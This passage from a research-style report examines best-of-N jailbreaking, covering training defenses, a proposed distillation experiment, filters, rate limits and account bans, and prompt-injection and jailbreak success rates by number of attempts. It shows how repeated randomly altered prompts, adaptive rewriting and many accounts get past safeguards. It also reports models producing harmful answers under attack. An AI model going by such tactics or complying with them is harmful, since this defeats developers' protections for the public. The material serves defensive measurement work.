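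Fail-closed training had an advantage in this comparison because its training data included 200 other prompts from the same collection. The models answered slightly fewer ordinary prompts after training. The share fell from 99.3% to 97.4% for Llama2-7B and from 97.5% to 97.1% for Gemma2-2B. Conversation scores fell from 6.0 to 5.5 out of 10 for Llama2-7B and from 6.8 to 6.4 for Gemma2-2B.

These harmless prompts had ordinary spelling and capitalization, so a model could pass the test and still refuse any prompt with scrambled letters. Such a model would look safe under best-of-*N* jailbreaking without being better at recognizing harm.

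### Choosing among the answers of a trained model

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) combined safety training with best-of-*n* selection. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a safety policy before it answers, in this case by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. The researchers found that the trained models still gave some unsafe answers, and that during these answers their internal states were more similar to those of the model before training.

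For each prompt, the system generated eight responses, scored them by this similarity, and returned the one whose internal state differed most from the earlier model's. Across 42 combinations of models, this reduced the attack success rate on three benchmarks by an average of 28% to 35%, compared with generating a single response. It also lowered mathematics scores by about 8% and general knowledge scores by about 11%.

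Selection made almost no difference under an adaptive attack, in which another language model rewrote the request over up to eight rounds:

| Model | Before deliberative alignment | After, one response | After, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68% | 18% | 18% |

Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the training. Selection may have added little because an adaptive attack searches for wordings that almost always get a harmful answer. If a wording succeeds 99% of the time, all eight responses will be harmful 92% of the time, leaving no safe response to select. Another possible explanation is that the score often ranks a harmful response above a safe one. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

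The experiment provides little evidence about best-of-*n* distillation because it tested selection, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Selection can screen the responses to any wording an attacker uses, while a distilled model has to generalize from its training prompts. But someone who obtains the weights can skip selection, whereas distillation changes the weights themselves. The attack was also very different from trying thousands of independent random changes to a prompt.

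### Training on altered prompts

A more direct defense against random changes is to train the model on altered prompts. Vega and colleagues tested a related method on Zephyr 7B, a model that had received adversarial training. During that training, an automated search added fixed-length text that weakened the model's refusals, and the model learned to refuse despite it.

The training also gave the model some protection against random text and random character changes, neither of which it had seen during training. Protection against random text was weaker when the text was shorter, and it kept growing somewhat beyond the length used in training. The model also refused more harmless prompts as the random text grew longer. The researchers suspect that it had partly learned to refuse any prompt containing a long enough piece of gibberish.

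*Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (2025) describes a defense that creates training data by randomly dropping tokens from harmful prompts, then uses that data to find and correct the layers of a model most responsible for harmful answers.

Consistency training instead teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the original. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the model answers a plain request, then learns to give the same answer when a jailbreak surrounds that request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains on 100 HarmBench requests and jailbreaks built from them, and tests on another 100 requests. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) also trains parts of the model's internal activity to stay the same. These jailbreaks mostly add misleading context,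 such as a role-play, rather than random spelling changes.

Even if training made a model respond to every rewording of a prompt as it does to the plain wording, an attacker could still succeed by repeating the prompt. If the plain wording succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success within 10,000 attempts.

Ideal best-of-*n* training has the opposite weakness of doing little about wordings that usually succeed. Consistency training could make the model resist those wordings, so the two methods might work better together than either alone.

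### The missing experiment

InfAlign is the closest existing test of training that accounts for drawing several samples. It improved the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5% but did not measure attack success. Researchers could already attack Gemma 1.1 7B, which Google trained with J-BOND, but they would have no matching version trained without J-BOND for comparison.

A suitable experiment would start from one open-weight model that already refuses most harmful requests. The researchers would first measure *q* for each test request, then distill the model separately with *n* = 2, 4 and 16. They would need several values of *n* because errors in the reward model could make a large *n* less safe than a small one.

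Each distilled model needs a control with the same base policy, prompts, reward model and amount of training, but with the rank itself as the reward instead of its logarithm. The researchers would adjust the KL penalty until both models had moved equally far from the base policy on the same prompts. At the KL divergence of exact best-of-4, a request with *q* = 10% should have a *p* of 0.01% after distillation and 0.47% in the control. Over 1,000 attempts, the attacker's chance of success would be 9.5% against the distilled model and 99% against the control, a difference that even a fairly small experiment could detect.

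Another test could compare the distilled model with the untrained base policy using best-of-*n* selection. If the base policy with selection resisted the attack but the distilled model did not, distillation would be the cause. If both failed in the same way, the reward model would be the more likely cause.

The attack would make up to 10,000 attempts at each of about 200 requests. With 200 requests, a success rate of 20% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, half the error with 50 requests. The base policy, three distilled models and three controls would together produce up to 14 million responses. Selection needs *n* responses per attempt, so the researchers might test it with fewer attempts.

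Each run should continue after the first success. *Escaping Alignment* uses complete runs to calculate the chance that a random subset of *N* attempts contains no success. This avoids the artificial flattening caused by reshuffling runs that stopped early, and also gives an estimate of *p* for each request.

The attack should include kinds of random changes that were absent from training. If the distilled model resists only the kinds it was trained on, an attacker can switch to others. The researchers should report results for familiar and new kinds separately, because a single average could hide a small share of wordings that still work.

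People should grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the reward model used in training should play no part in the grading. Graders could read several flagged answers for each request, since reading all of them would be impractical. They should also read a random sample of the answers that the automated judges passed. When Biroli did this for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, he estimated that 3% of the answers both judges passed were harmful, with a confidence interval of 1% to 9%. Granite flagged 4.4% of all answers, and only 14% of those flags were correct, so the judges may have missed more harmful answers than they found.

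The researchers should also measure how often each model refuses ordinary prompts and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, both with and without random changes. If distillation lowered the attack success rate only by making the model refuse anything misspelled, the model would refuse the harmless prompts more often when they were altered.

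## Filters, usage limits and reporting by number of attempts

Most people use a commercial model through its developer's website or API, where the developer has defenses besides training. The developer can filter prompts and answers, which lowers *p*, and slow down or ban users who keep trying to jailbreak the model, which lowers *N*.

### What a filter does to the odds

An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. With either filter, an attempt succeeds only if the model complies and the filter misses the exchange. If the model complies once in 1,000 attempts and an independent filter misses 5% of harmful exchanges, the chance *p* that an attempt succeeds falls from 0.001 to 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.00005. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to about 5%.

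Capping the attacker at 50 attempts would have the same effect without a filter, because the chance of success depends almost entirely on *p* × *N* when *p* is small. For the same reason, an attacker who can make 20 times as many attempts cancels out the filter. With both the filter and the cap, the chance of success falls to 0.25%.

The calculation assumes that the filter misses harmful exchanges at random. Suppose instead that it always misses one request in 20 and always catches the other 19. Its average miss rate is still 5%, and the average success rate across all 20 requests after 1,000 attempts each is about 3%, lower than with random misses. But the filter has no effect on the request it misses, so *p* stays at 0.001 for that request and 1,000 attempts still have a 63% chance of at least one success.

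A filter may also do worse on the prompts that get past the model, if whatever makes the harm hard for the model to detect also makes it hard for the filter to detect. The relevant figure is therefore the filter's miss rate on attempts where the model complies.

### A test on randomly altered prompts

In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) measured that rate for an input filter. A language model judges whether each prompt asks for something dangerous or tries to trick the model that will answer it. The judge's verdicts vary, so the filter collects five per prompt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, and 25 with the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each "yes" adds two points and each "no" subtracts one. A positive total blocks the prompt, so two "yes" verdicts out of five are enough.

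The researchers repeated the attack of Hughes and colleagues on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 5,000 altered versions of each of the 159 HarmBench requests. An automated grader counted 3.4% of the 795,000 attempts as successes. They tested the filter on random samples of the successful and unsuccessful prompts, along with four other sets:

| Prompts | Number | Blocked, Claude as judge | Blocked, Llama as judge |
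|---|---|---|---|
| Original harmful requests | 159 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Altered, successful for Hughes and colleagues | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| Altered, successful against Llama | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Altered, unsuccessful against Llama | 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Altered, outcome not tested | 1,590 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary prompts | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

When used as a filter, Llama blocked nearly all the prompts that had jailbroken it, so a model can recognize a request as harmful even when it would have answered it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a prompt clear enough for the model to answer is usually clear enough for the filter to judge.

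They expect the filter to multiply the number of attempts an attack needs by roughly 500 without changing the exponent of the power law. In that case, 10,000 attempts with the filter would achieve about as much as 20 without it. The power law for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a success rate of about 24% at 20 attempts, compared with the 78% that Hughes and colleagues measured at 10,000. A filter that stops 99.8% of successful prompts could therefore still let an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts succeed on nearly a quarter of requests.

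However, the misses seem to be concentrated in a few requests. With Claude as the judge, the filter missed seven altered prompts, and five of them were versions of two requests for offensive writing. It missed three versions of one request, and the unsuccessful and untested sets contained about 16 versions of each request on average. For that request, the filter might make the attack only about five times harder, although three misses give a very rough estimate.

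The filter wrongly blocked only one of the 250 ordinary prompts for Llama and none for Claude. The upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals are 2.2% and 1.5%. But the researchers did not alter the ordinary prompts, so they didn't test whether the filter would also block a harmless prompt full of typing errors. They think the alterations themselves probably made harmful prompts look more suspicious.

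Checking answers worked less well than checking prompts. Llama blocked 760 of the 1,000 answers that the grader had counted as harmful, though some of the other 240 may have been harmless. In one answer counted as harmful, the model had suggested asking a chamber of commerce where to find garages that dismantle stolen cars. The output check blocked the answers to all three successful prompts that one version or the other of the input filter had missed, but a check that blocked 76% of answers at random would block all three 44% of the time.

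### Filters in commercial systems

A stricter filter misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's most capable generally available model that September, the company chose a "wider safety margin" for cybersecurity even though this meant blocking some harmless uses. It had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

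Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, and Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. A more accurate filter could block fewer requests and be just as robust, but the number of blocks can't be used to tell how many harmful exchanges the filter misses. When Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, a different Claude model answers the user, which makes false alarms less disruptive.

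Instructions that the developer adds to every conversation can also lower *p*. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that such instructions made the model handle harmful requests better on Anthropic's website than through the API without them.

Adding defenses does not always stop repeated attempts. Hughes and colleagues attacked Cygnet, a system from the security company Gray Swan that protected Llama 3 with circuit breakers and other, undisclosed defenses. They succeeded on 67% of requests after adjusting the instructions given to the system.

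### Limiting the number of attempts

A rate limit slows an attacker down without necessarily reducing the total number of attempts. At 100 attempts a day, 10,000 attempts take 100 days. Permanently capping attempts at 100 per request, rather than allowing 10,000, would have only about halved the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 78% to 41%.

Account bans make *N* depend on how quickly the provider detects an attack. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of leading to a ban, the attacker succeeds before the ban about 9% of the time (0.1 ÷ 1.1) and needs 11 accounts on average. Adding the filter that misses 5% of harmful exchanges raises the average to about 200 accounts.

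An input filter also helps detect attackers, because it checks the harmful request on every attempt. If it catches 95% of these requests, an attacker is blocked about 19 times in 20 prompts. An ordinary user with a false alarm rate of 0.4% has less than a 0.01% chance of three or more blocks in 20 prompts. A biologist whose work resembles a forbidden topic could still trigger many false alarms. An output filter gives less warning, since the model rarely produces a harmful answer for it to catch.

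Providers can also compare prompts with one another. Random alterations leave a request recognizable, so hundreds of near-duplicates from one account suggest an attack even if no single prompt looks alarming. In May 2025, Anthropic described a system in which fast classifiers block harmful exchanges and more powerful ones look for jailbreak attempts afterward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise separates monitoring and account enforcement from safeguards that act while the model is answering.

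None of these limits applies to someone who downloads an open-weight model. That person can run it without the developer's filters or the risk of a ban, and can make as many attempts as their hardware allows. Any remaining protection has to come from the model itself, so training-based defenses matter more for open-weight models.

### Prompt injection by number of attempts

Most published attack success rates by number of attempts are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that a model reads while working for someone else. The user is the victim, so banning the user's account would not stop the attacker. These figures can't be used as jailbreak success rates, because in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

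The table compares several results for Anthropic's Claude Opus models with what the formula would predict if every test case had the same *p*. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction with equal *p* |
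|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are lower because some cases are much harder than others, as with jailbreaks. Gray Swan used different tests for Opus 4.5 and the two later models, so the table does not show how much the models improved. On the test used for Opus 5 in July 2026, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

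In December, the lowest rates on Gray Swan's public tracker were 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, again within 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these figures and a rate of 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan now has version 2.0 of this benchmark, so the December rates may not be comparable with July's.

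The same model can be much easier to attack in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With additional safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1%.

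Some evaluations allow many attempts but still report the success rate per attempt. Anthropic gave its own best-of-*N* attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and found that new safeguards lowered the success rate on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% of attacks. If every attempt in every environment had a 1.4% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once in 76% of environments. If all the successes came from a few environments where the attack always worked, the attacker would succeed in only 1.4% of environments. Readers therefore need to know whether a developer is reporting the share of attempts that succeed or the share of environments where at least one attempt does.

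Developers also differ in how much they publish. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI gave a single score, and neither Google nor Meta showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts.

### Measures of jailbreaks by users

Institutes that test jailbreaks by users often report a single attempt, a cost or a length of time instead of ASR@*N*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The newest results, from November 2026, are:

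| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

According to iAfrica, the tracker also shows that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. The single-attempt averages don't measure how much the safeguards weaken, but Feng and colleagues' method could estimate ASR@1,000 from about 100 attempts per request.

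Gray Swan's public competition that month shows how uneven the odds can be. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Only 1,179 participants ever succeeded, with an average of 133 successes each. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, almost anyone who sent 1,200 would have succeeded at least once. Differences in skill and effort probably explain part of this unevenness, and the reuse of prompts that had already worked may also contribute.

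*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of attempts on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, spread over 7,826 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. An even split would give at most about 15 attempts per request for each model and kind of attack, far too few to detect a *p* of 0.001 on any one request.

FAR.AI, a research organization, instead estimates the cost of a reliable jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. At the price Hughes and colleagues paid to attack GPT-4o in 2024, $300 would have bought about 3,300 attempts. The cost of a jailbreak reflects both *p* and the price of each attempt, but it changes whenever providers change their prices.

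The US Government Accountability Office measured how long four widely used chatbots took to comply with requests they had initially refused. All four complied within 12 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published a draft system for rating jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* lists its four components: how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The number of attempts is not a separate component, so two jailbreaks could get the same rating even if one works on the first attempt and the other needs hundreds, unless raters count repetition as making a jailbreak harder to use or find.
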